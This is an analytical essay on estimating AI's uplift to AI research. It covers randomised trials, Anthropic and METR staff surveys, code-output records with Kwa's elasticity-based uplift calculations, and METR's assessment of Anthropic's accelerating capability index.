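### Randomising when few people will work without AI

A trial with an AI-free group is still feasible, but only in a narrower form. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that more people comply. Setting everyone the same task would stop participants from holding back tasks they would hate to do by hand. Assigning each developer to use AI on every task or on none would also prevent this, but it would give AI enthusiasts more reason not to take part and require more participants for the same precision.

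An AI company could avoid refusals by making a trial part of the job. It would lose more output the larger the uplift was. At a researcher uplift of 2, each person would lose half a week's output for every week without AI. People who seldom work without AI may also get worse at doing so. One developer in METR's follow-up compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A control group that is out of practice would make AI look more useful than a comparison with researchers in 2022 would. That is a fair comparison for a company wondering whether it could give up its AI tools today, but it would exaggerate how much faster research has become since AI arrived.

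*We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests using old records instead, such as the completion times METR collected from people who did its time-horizon tasks without AI. Someone with the latest AI could do the same tasks, and nobody new would have to work without it. But models can now do many of those tasks alone, so the result would show little about people and AI working together.

The essay's other main proposal is to compare people using one model with people using its successor, as METR's pilot did. The essay estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks of about an hour would cost roughly $10,000. The pilot also limited active human time rather than elapsed time, which makes it easier to deal with agents that work while people do something else.

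Comparing successive models shows how fast uplift is growing, but not how large it is. In the pilot, Fable 5's speedup over working by hand was 1.8 times whatever Opus 4.6's was on the same task. The growth may be more useful to forecasters, because whether the feedback loop sustains itself depends on how fast the speedup rises as models improve. But companies train their models to do the tasks that are easiest to grade, so these trials may show faster growth than people get in their everyday work. Multiplying the results over several generations of models would compound any overestimate.

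Other studies don't use random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared the output of 802 developers at one company before and after they started using AI. This design didn't require anyone to stop using AI, but the company had told its engineers to double the number of code changes they completed, which was also the study's measure of output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched developers with similar ones in data on more than 100,000 people. Matching can account for differences that researchers can see, but a developer may also start using AI because a busy period is coming, which the data may not show.

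A trial could also make use of developers' refusals to work without AI. The essay on uplift studies proposes letting participants choose between a better model and more money, which would show how much they value the better model. Offering extra pay for working without any AI would show how much they value AI as a whole. However, this would measure only what people think AI is worth to them, and the developers in METR's first trial would have paid for tools that slowed them down.

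## Surveys of staff at AI companies

The easiest way to estimate uplift is to ask people who use AI how much it helps them. A survey doesn't require anyone to work without AI, and a company can ask about a model it hasn't released. Most of what outsiders know about uplift inside leading companies comes from such self-reports, nearly all from Anthropic. The typical answer has risen from a little over 1 to about 12 in two years.

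### The answers so far

| Date | Respondents | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 4 researchers at leading companies | Effect of AI on the rate of algorithmic progress | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | Work done in the same time | 1.5 |
| November 2025 | 18 Anthropic staff | Productivity with Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Productivity with Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 |
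| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff, informally | Uplift from internal models | About 12 |

The AI Futures Project ran the earliest survey, which asked about research speedup for a whole company. Later surveys asked people about their own work, so comparing their results directly with the first survey's exaggerates the rise. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, research speedups of 1.1 to 1.2 correspond to researcher uplifts of about 1.2 to 1.4. The project also suspected that at least two respondents had confused research speedup with researcher uplift. Another researcher at a leading company, asked a few months later, put the speedup at 2.

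According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, Anthropic staff in August 2025 used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and reported a 50 per cent gain in productivity, two to three times the gain they recalled from a year earlier. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked them to choose from bands such as "0-20% more done in the same time". It divided gains into 20-point bands but had a single option for getting less done.

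For the November survey, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Participants spent more than two hours testing Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks before giving an estimate. The median estimated gain was 100 per cent and the mean was 220 per cent. In February, with a newer model, the median was still 100 per cent, but the mean had fallen to 152 per cent. One person can easily sway the results in samples this small. The February answers ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, and without one answer of 700 per cent the mean would have been about 115 per cent.

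The March poll was much larger. Anthropic asked people to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The latest figure has the least evidence to support it, since Cotra attributes it to informal self-reports, with no published sample or question.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published comparable surveys. In May, METR (2026) listed earlier surveys of engineers and researchers, and the only company surveys on the list were Anthropic's.

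### How the wording changes the answer

In METR's own survey, reported gains from AI depended heavily on the question. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about their gains in several different ways. The median answer was that tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. For questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. These answers amount to gains of 40 to 200 per cent, a fivefold difference among the same people.

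METR asked respondents three questions about value. The first was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second was what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. METR intended the answers to these two questions to be roughly reciprocals, but they differed noticeably. The third was how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected larger numbers for this question because extra people add less value than extra speed, but it didn't clearly find them.

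METR gives an example of extra work that raises speed more than value. An academic spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the work, the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI.

Anthropic's March poll guards against this by limiting the comparison to projects people would have worked on anyway. But "output" can still mean either the quantity of work or its value, and Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. It expects the true uplift was somewhat below 4.

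Anthropic first published the figure without the survey question, and Redwood Research objected that outsiders couldn't tell what a fourfold gain meant. It might mean a researcher uplift of 4, that AI helped as much as having four times the staff, or that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. Redwood Research's impression was that Anthropic employees who had thought about researcher uplift in detail would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

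Survey results also depend on who responds. In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains, and METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. The employees may have been more accurate because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in METR's first trial. They may also have overcorrected for that gap, or their work may have suited AI less. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so those with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

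METR also looked closely at seven people who answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both were overstating their gains. METR concluded that AI agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there it suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value.

### The survey in Anthropic's risk report

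Anthropic also used the February 2026 survey in a risk report that month, to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had saturated most of the company's automated tests, so the argument rested mainly on what the 16 staff members surveyed thought it could do. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey was too weak to support the argument.

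The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so someone who thought it almost impossible had to choose the same answer as someone who put the chance just under 50 per cent. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people enter any percentage.

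Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in summaries of the conversations. But following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey, because those people may find it harder to repeat their answers in conversation.

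METR thought the survey's framing could also have led staff to understate the model's abilities. Anthropic named the safety threshold in the survey's title and told staff in the opening line that it would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached that threshold. The table containing the crucial question had a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people could judge how much a model they had hardly used would improve with better tools.

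METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic about the risk, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports of the model automating research after months of public use. It objected that the survey couldn't establish that conclusion.

People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, which probably inflates the productivity estimates, whereas the framing and follow-up in this survey could have made the model look less capable. Because these biases run in opposite directions, no single correction would work for every question in a staff survey.

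Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. The total was five of 18, compared with five of 16 for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. The median productivity estimate doubled between the two models, while opinion on replacing an entry-level researcher hardly changed. A modest shift in opinion could easily go unnoticed in samples this small, but the comparison is a reason not to treat a jump in reported productivity as an equal jump towards automation.

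### The constant-bias argument

The AI Futures Project's forecasters accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate. They argue that the trend can still be informative, because if people exaggerate to the same degree every time, the growth in their answers is real even though the level is too high.

The forecasters track uplift minus 1, which is the gain over working without AI. They interpret staff surveys as showing that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every 2.0 months. They lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-run trend in Anthropic's capabilities index, which makes uplift look as if it is growing faster than it normally would.

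The forecasters' starting value is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's survey. In August 2025, seven months before the March poll, staff reported a gain of 0.5, twice the forecasters' figure. The reported gain then rose sixfold by March, doubling every 2.7 months.

If the exaggeration also grew, the real gain grew more slowly than the reported one. The doubling time is then

months elapsed ÷ log₂(growth in the reported gain ÷ growth in the exaggeration)

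where exaggeration is the reported gain divided by the real one. The table gives the result in months.

| Reported uplift | Period | Exaggeration constant | Exaggeration doubled | Exaggeration tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 4 | 7 months to March 2026 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 to 4 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 4 to 12 | March to November 2026 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 28 |
| 1.5 to 12 | August 2025 to November 2026 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

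A growing exaggeration matters less in a longer series. If the exaggeration tripled, the doubling time for March to November would lengthen to more than two years, but the doubling time for the full 15 months would lengthen only from 3.4 months to 5.2.

A constant bias leaves the doubling time unchanged only if it multiplies the gain. People might instead overestimate their whole speed by a constant factor, which was about 1.5 in METR's first trial. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true uplift was 1.0 in August 2025 and 2.7 in March 2026. The gain then started from zero, so it has no doubling time. If the factor was 1.2, uplift rose from 1.25 to 3.3 and the gain doubled every 2.2 months. Under this kind of bias, AI helps staff less than they report, but the gain is growing faster than their reports imply.

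There are good reasons to suspect that the exaggeration has grown. If better AI makes the work on the academic's website 100 times as fast as doing it by hand, rather than 30 times, the apparent speedup of the whole week rises from 3.9 to 10.9. That is close to the reported rise from 4 to 12, yet the week's work may be no more valuable than before. People also have less recent experience of working without AI, which they have to imagine when they estimate the speedup. One employee quoted by Anthropic hadn't personally written any code for about five months.

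Staff can also overrate a new model at first. Anthropic reports that in the early weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than it had seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only on the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff had underrated.

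The exaggeration could also have shrunk as people gained experience with AI agents and heard about METR's results. Outside estimates offer a partial check. Kwa used the growth in Anthropic's code output to estimate researcher uplift from coding agents at about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026, while Greenblatt had guessed 1.55 overall in April. Staff reported 4, which overstates the gain (uplift minus 1) by a factor of 2 if Kwa is right, or 5.5 if Greenblatt is. If staff were accurate in August 2025, when the gain they reported was 0.5, Kwa's estimate gives a doubling time of about 4.4 months, but Greenblatt's gives almost no growth, to 0.55. However, staff are unlikely to have been accurate in August and so far off seven months later.

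Cotra infers an uplift of about 10 for the autumn from a doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is close to the 12 that staff report. This agreement is weak evidence for the self-reports, because Greenblatt's formula gives an uplift of only 5.3 for the same doubling.

### Direction, rate and level

Changes in the sample and the wording could explain part of the rise in Anthropic's figures. METR avoided this problem by asking the same people the same value question about different years. The median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, so the gain doubled in about seven months. The respondents expected 2.5 by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Anthropic's staff compared August 2025 with their memory of a year earlier, and the gains they reported imply a doubling time of 8 to 12 months. These slower rates rely on memory, and neither covers the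 period since Anthropic's staff gained access to its strongest internal models.

The most secure finding is that uplift grew. If real uplift had not grown between August 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic's staff would have to have exaggerated their gain 22 times as much at the end as at the start. The rate of growth is less certain. A doubling time of three to seven months fits most of the figures, but the shorter end of that range relies on comparing different samples and questions.

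The level of the speedup is much less certain than its growth rate. The estimates of 1.55 and 4 for the spring of 2026 imply gains of 0.55 and 3, which differ by a factor of more than five. If the gain doubles every four months, it would take about ten months to grow from the lower estimate to the higher one. Forecasters who take the growth rate from the surveys still need another source for the starting level.

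Better surveys could narrow the gap. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means than an unbiased sample of all employees, and suggests that a third party run the same survey at every company. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may be more objective about other people's gains than employees are about their own.

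METR also asked how much salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 per cent. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit when employees become more productive. It suggests also asking employers, and taking the tools away from some respondents so that the choice has consequences.

METR hopes to survey the same people again, and it would be useful to compare their new answers with the 2.5 they forecast for March 2027. If they report a much larger figure by then, either AI will have improved faster than they expected or their standard for judging it will have shifted. Work samples from the same people could help show which.

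## Records of code and research work

A company's records avoid some of the problems with asking its staff. Programmers keep shared code in version-control software, which logs who changed each line and when. The logs go back to before AI tools existed and don't rely on anyone's memory. But they only track code, and a company can produce more code without doing more research.

### What companies disclose

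Anthropic's figure of over 80 per cent refers to merged lines, which are lines that engineers have added to the company's shared production codebase. Anthropic counts a line as Claude's if its records attribute it to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated. Company leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more for all code, including scripts and experiments.

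The company's other headline number suggests that the undercount is substantial. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes exactly 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent is 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge in total. Engineers are unlikely to write more by hand now than they did before coding agents. If they wrote half as much, Claude's share would be about 94 per cent.

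*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure that AI generates 50 per cent of new code at Google. New code may include code that nobody merges, so the gap between Google and Anthropic could come partly from how each company counts. The OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reported count tasks instead of lines. One of them is that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

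Researchers who count tasks can ask how much of each task AI does. In Anthropic's description, junior engineers carry out tasks that someone else has specified, experienced engineers receive a goal and design the method, and the most senior engineers decide which problems are worth working on. By May 2026 Claude could devise the method in engineering work, but people were still much better at choosing goals.

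Anthropic sorts the tasks in its records of Claude Code sessions into four grades, from trivial to open-ended. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two to three days.

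These success rates have two weaknesses. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and staff chose which tasks to give Claude. If staff learned not to give Claude the tasks it fails, the success rate would rise even if the model had not improved.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three public measures of AI development, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). They cover how far AI is building its own next version, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and which resources are driving capability. Anthropic published a snapshot of its internal figures with the proposal.

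### Why the share of code says little

The share of code that AI writes can approach 100 per cent whether or not anyone gets more done. Suppose the share rises from 90 to 99 per cent. If AI now writes lines that people used to type, total output may not have changed. If people still type as much as before, total output has risen tenfold.

At Anthropic, the share of code written by AI quickly lost its value as a measure. Kwa writes that AI already produced most of the company's code in the last quarter of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, while the share could not have doubled because it was already more than half.

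The share also leaves out decisions about what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better.

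### From eight times the code to 2.83

Lines of code merged per engineer are more informative because they have no upper limit. At Anthropic the number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, which provides a stable baseline. Kwa asks what an eightfold rise since then implies about researcher uplift.

Eight times as much code isn't the same as a coding uplift of 8, because researchers may also have changed how much of their time they spend coding. If M is the increase in code output and g is coding uplift, then

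M = g × (share of time spent coding now ÷ share before AI)

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes that AI helps with nothing else. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the share of time spent coding doesn't change, and

researcher uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI.

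Cobb-Douglas is the special case in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other research work is 1. For other values, and assuming that researchers always divide their time so as to get the most research done, Kwa derives

researcher uplift = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ ÷ (researcher uplift)^(σ − 1)

Anthropic has published M but not g, so he solves the two equations for g and the uplift.

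| σ | Coding uplift | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The overall uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects offset each other. When σ is 0.5, extra code is not worth much without more thinking to go with it, so researchers move most of their coding hours to other work, which rises by two thirds. For code output to have risen eightfold despite this shift, AI must have made coding 23 times as fast. When σ is 2, extra code is worth more, so researchers spend more time coding and do less other work. A coding uplift of 4.8 is then enough to explain the eightfold rise.

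The agreement is partly luck, because σ drops out of the answer, to a first approximation, when M is e², or about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. If output reached 30 times its old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 with σ at 0.5, 5.5 with σ at 1 and 8.5 with σ at 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's output per engineer keeps rising.

The uplift depends much more on the share of researchers' time that originally went to coding. It is 1.9 if that share was 30 per cent and 4.3 if it was 70 per cent. Kwa acknowledges being unsure of the share and sets it at one half for simplicity.

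Kwa also tries a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. In the middle case, researchers split their coding time equally between the two before AI. AI makes the low-stakes code 23 times as fast to write and the high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, and researcher uplift is 2.49. Over the range of splits he finds plausible, uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

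With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.83 converts to a research speedup of 1.77. This is compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 account of Mythos Preview, in which the company said that AI fell well short of doubling its overall pace of progress and that the gains were more in engineering than in research judgement.

### Discounting the code

AI may use more lines of code than a person would to do the same job. METR's first trial offers some evidence, because ten of its developers finished tasks both with and without AI. When they could use AI, they added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (between 1.22 and 2.57). If Claude's code at Anthropic is longer than human code by the same factor, real output has risen 4.4-fold instead of eightfold.

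Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and he has the impression that newer models aren't much wordier than earlier ones. Even if all of that early rise was padding, the later rise from 2.5 to 8 is a factor of 3.2, which implies an uplift of 1.8. The argument is weaker if researchers have stopped reading the code, because nobody would notice it getting longer.

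Some of the new code may also do things that are barely worth doing. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching long-running agents and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The fixes were clearly useful, but the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years, and nobody had thought them worth that much time.

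Suppose half of the extra code at Anthropic is worthless. The extra code is seven times the old amount, so the total useful code is 4.5 times the old amount. Researcher uplift is then 4.5^0.5, or 2.1, and research speedup is 1.5.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, would discount the increase further. He agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher, but thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much because of one number. He calculates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold and the argument "falls apart".

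| Assumption | Real increase in code | Researcher uplift | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Half of the extra code is worthless | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rush's discounts | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Rush's discounts remove more than two thirds of the code but only about a quarter of the research speedup, because converting code to research shrinks errors along with everything else. The gain over working without AI falls more sharply, from 77 per cent to 29 per cent. His case also still assumes that AI does not speed up the other half of the job. If AI made that half 1.3 times as fast, his uplift would be 1.8 and Kwa's original figure would be 3.2.

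The figure also depends on who counts as an engineer. Anthropic divides the amount of code by the number of people who have contributed in the previous twelve months. If sales staff have started to write a little code with Claude, they lower the average and hide some of the uplift. If occasional contributors have stopped, the average rises even if nobody has become more productive, though Kwa thinks this unlikely. Rush considers the choice of population a bigger problem than Kwa does. The figure is also a mean, so a few people who run large numbers of agents could account for much of it.

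The most serious doubt is whether researchers move their hours to wherever they do the most good, since the insensitivity to σ holds only if they do. Kwa concedes that they may not, because coding with AI can be more fun than other work, and METR's first trial found developers using AI when it slowed them down. Suppose Anthropic's researchers still spend half their time coding, even though other work has become the bottleneck. If they produce eight times the code and no more of anything else, uplift is 1.8 when σ is 0.5 (compared with 2.75 in Kwa's table) and 1.26 when σ is 0.25.

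### Where the extra code goes

Data from other companies show what happens to extra code after someone writes it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms that share data with Jellyfish, a company that analyses the work of engineering teams. The records cover 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, project tasks and meetings. The paper compares firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all.

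Coding agents increased lines of code by 30 per cent and pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a programmer submits for review, by 23 per cent. But when Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that firms completed and put into use, as well as whole projects and features, they found only small increases that could have been chance. They could rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. The tasks didn't appear to have become larger either, based on a model that predicts how long an engineer would need for each one.

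They trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

It is easy to read too much into this result, because output would have grown much less than code even if reviews had gone as smoothly as before. If half of an engineer's job is coding, 30 per cent more code gives only 14 per cent more output under Kwa's formula, and 23 per cent more pull requests gives 11 per cent. Both figures are close to the upper limit of 12 per cent. The 30 per cent is also an average over whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the agents.

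The findings of Demirer and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the formula. In their data from GitHub, where most of the world's programmers share code, developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They saved 2.8 times as many separate changes and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. The formula predicts an uplift of 4.2 when applied to lines of code, but only 1.6 when applied to pull requests.

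Lines of code therefore seem to be the most inflated measure of coding output, and Anthropic's eightfold figure is based on them. A count of Anthropic's pull requests or finished projects over the same years would probably be more informative than a more exact count of its lines.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. Kwa argues that values below 0.5 can't be right for Anthropic. At 0.25, his equations imply that AI makes coding about 270 times as fast and that researchers spend less than 2 per cent of their time on it. This assumes that researchers allocate their time well. Someone who finds the low elasticity more believable than that assumption can conclude instead that researchers are writing far more code than their research needs. Kwa's elasticity is also a different one, between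 coding and the rest of a researcher's job.

Code output has also grown across the whole industry. According to Anthropic, GitHub recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion a year by mid-2026. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The need for customers to discover new software is less of an obstacle in research, because an AI company can use the tools it builds internally.

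Evidence from open-source projects is less clear about whether agents cause changes in code review. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, the opposite of what Chen and Stratton found in firms. But the same changes occurred in projects without agents, so Awan attributes them to wider trends rather than to the agents.

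Anthropic has run into the review bottleneck itself. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that in June 2026 Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, review and security now do. Anthropic's eightfold figure already allows for some of this, because it counts code only after engineers have merged it. Slow review may have kept the figure from rising further, but it isn't a reason to think that less code was merged than the figure shows.

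AI may also ease the review bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change at Anthropic before anyone can merge it. Anthropic estimates that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This helps human reviewers, but a tool that misses two thirds of such bugs can't yet replace them.

### Other records companies could keep

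*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the effects. Several use records that companies already have or could easily start to keep.

| Measure | What it records | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' use of time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | Which work AI has taken over, and how much time goes on oversight |
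| Capital share | Spending on compute as a percentage of all research spending | Whether machines are replacing paid staff |
| Distribution of compute | Compute used for each research activity | How much goes to running AI that does research |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people |
| Defects | Share of AI-generated work with faults, by level of oversight | Whether the extra output is any good |
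| Permission lists | Actions AI may take without human approval | How much the company trusts AI to do alone |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed score | The rate of algorithmic progress itself |

Records of researchers' time would do the most to settle the argument over Kwa's estimate. They would show how much of the job was coding before AI, if someone could reconstruct the figure for those years. They would also give evidence about the value of σ. If researchers allocate their time well, an eightfold rise in code means they now spend 17 per cent of their time coding if σ is 0.5, 50 per cent if σ is 1 and 83 per cent if σ is 2. If a company found its researchers still coding for half the week while experiments waited for someone to interpret them, it would have reason to distrust its code count. Chan and colleagues note that time tracking takes somewhat more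 effort to set up than recording headcount, the capital share or the distribution of compute, and that companies would have to manage privacy concerns.

The capital share is easier to calculate but harder to interpret, because it rises both when a company runs AI agents instead of hiring people and when it buys chips for a larger training run. The distribution of compute helps to separate these cases. If the capital share is growing because of agents, a rising part of the company's compute should go to running models internally. Neither measure captures the quality of the agents' work, so both could rise at a company whose agents achieve little.

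Headcount is likely to respond late to a research speedup. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of AI agents on employment, and a company whose researchers are becoming more productive may well want more of them. Chan and colleagues suggest also tracking the spread of performance among researchers, which useful AI tools could widen.

Compute efficiency is the closest of these records to a direct measure of research speedup because it measures what research produces. It would rise faster if AI were speeding up the search for better algorithms, but also if the company had given its researchers more chips for experiments. Attributing the faster rise to AI would require one of the other records as well.

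Companies may not want competitors to see some of these figures. Chan and colleagues propose that governments confidentially collect data on the capital share and the distribution of compute, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Such totals could hide the most important case, a single company that has automated much of its research while the others have not.

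## METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic

Trials, surveys and work records mostly measure what goes into AI research, and estimating the pace of progress from them takes several uncertain conversions. A more direct method is to check whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to. In the autumn of 2026 METR did this at Anthropic, using internal data that included scores for models the company had never released. It concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. Outsiders can check part of the conclusion about speed but very little of the conclusion about its cause.

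### Access and redactions

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. The work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared figures from pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It also provided its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for a future model.

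*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

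METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that a redaction existed and whether a finding depended on it. It published a table of the evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this evidence might not have settled how fast Anthropic was progressing, because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

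Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is convincing for details of how it trains its models, but weaker for a bare estimate of how fast its algorithms are improving, which would do little to help a competitor match that pace. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, but wants Congress to obtain the unredacted version, by subpoena if necessary.

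### The slope of the index

The public part of METR's case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indices of this kind estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test from the pattern of successes and failures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index that covers only mathematics:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

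where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

METR compared how fast AECI scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. It dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it. A steady rise in AECI scores corresponds roughly to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals, so if scores rise twice as fast, the horizon doubles in half the time.

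After October 2025, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's graph shows them rising about 29 points a year after that date, which implies about 15 points a year before it. Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. That assumption matters because old and new models have few informative tests in common. The old models fail nearly all the hard tasks and the new ones pass nearly all the easy ones, so the distance between the two groups depends partly on the assumed gaps in difficulty between tasks. When METR varied the assumption, the acceleration ranged from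 1.1, which is barely any speedup, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

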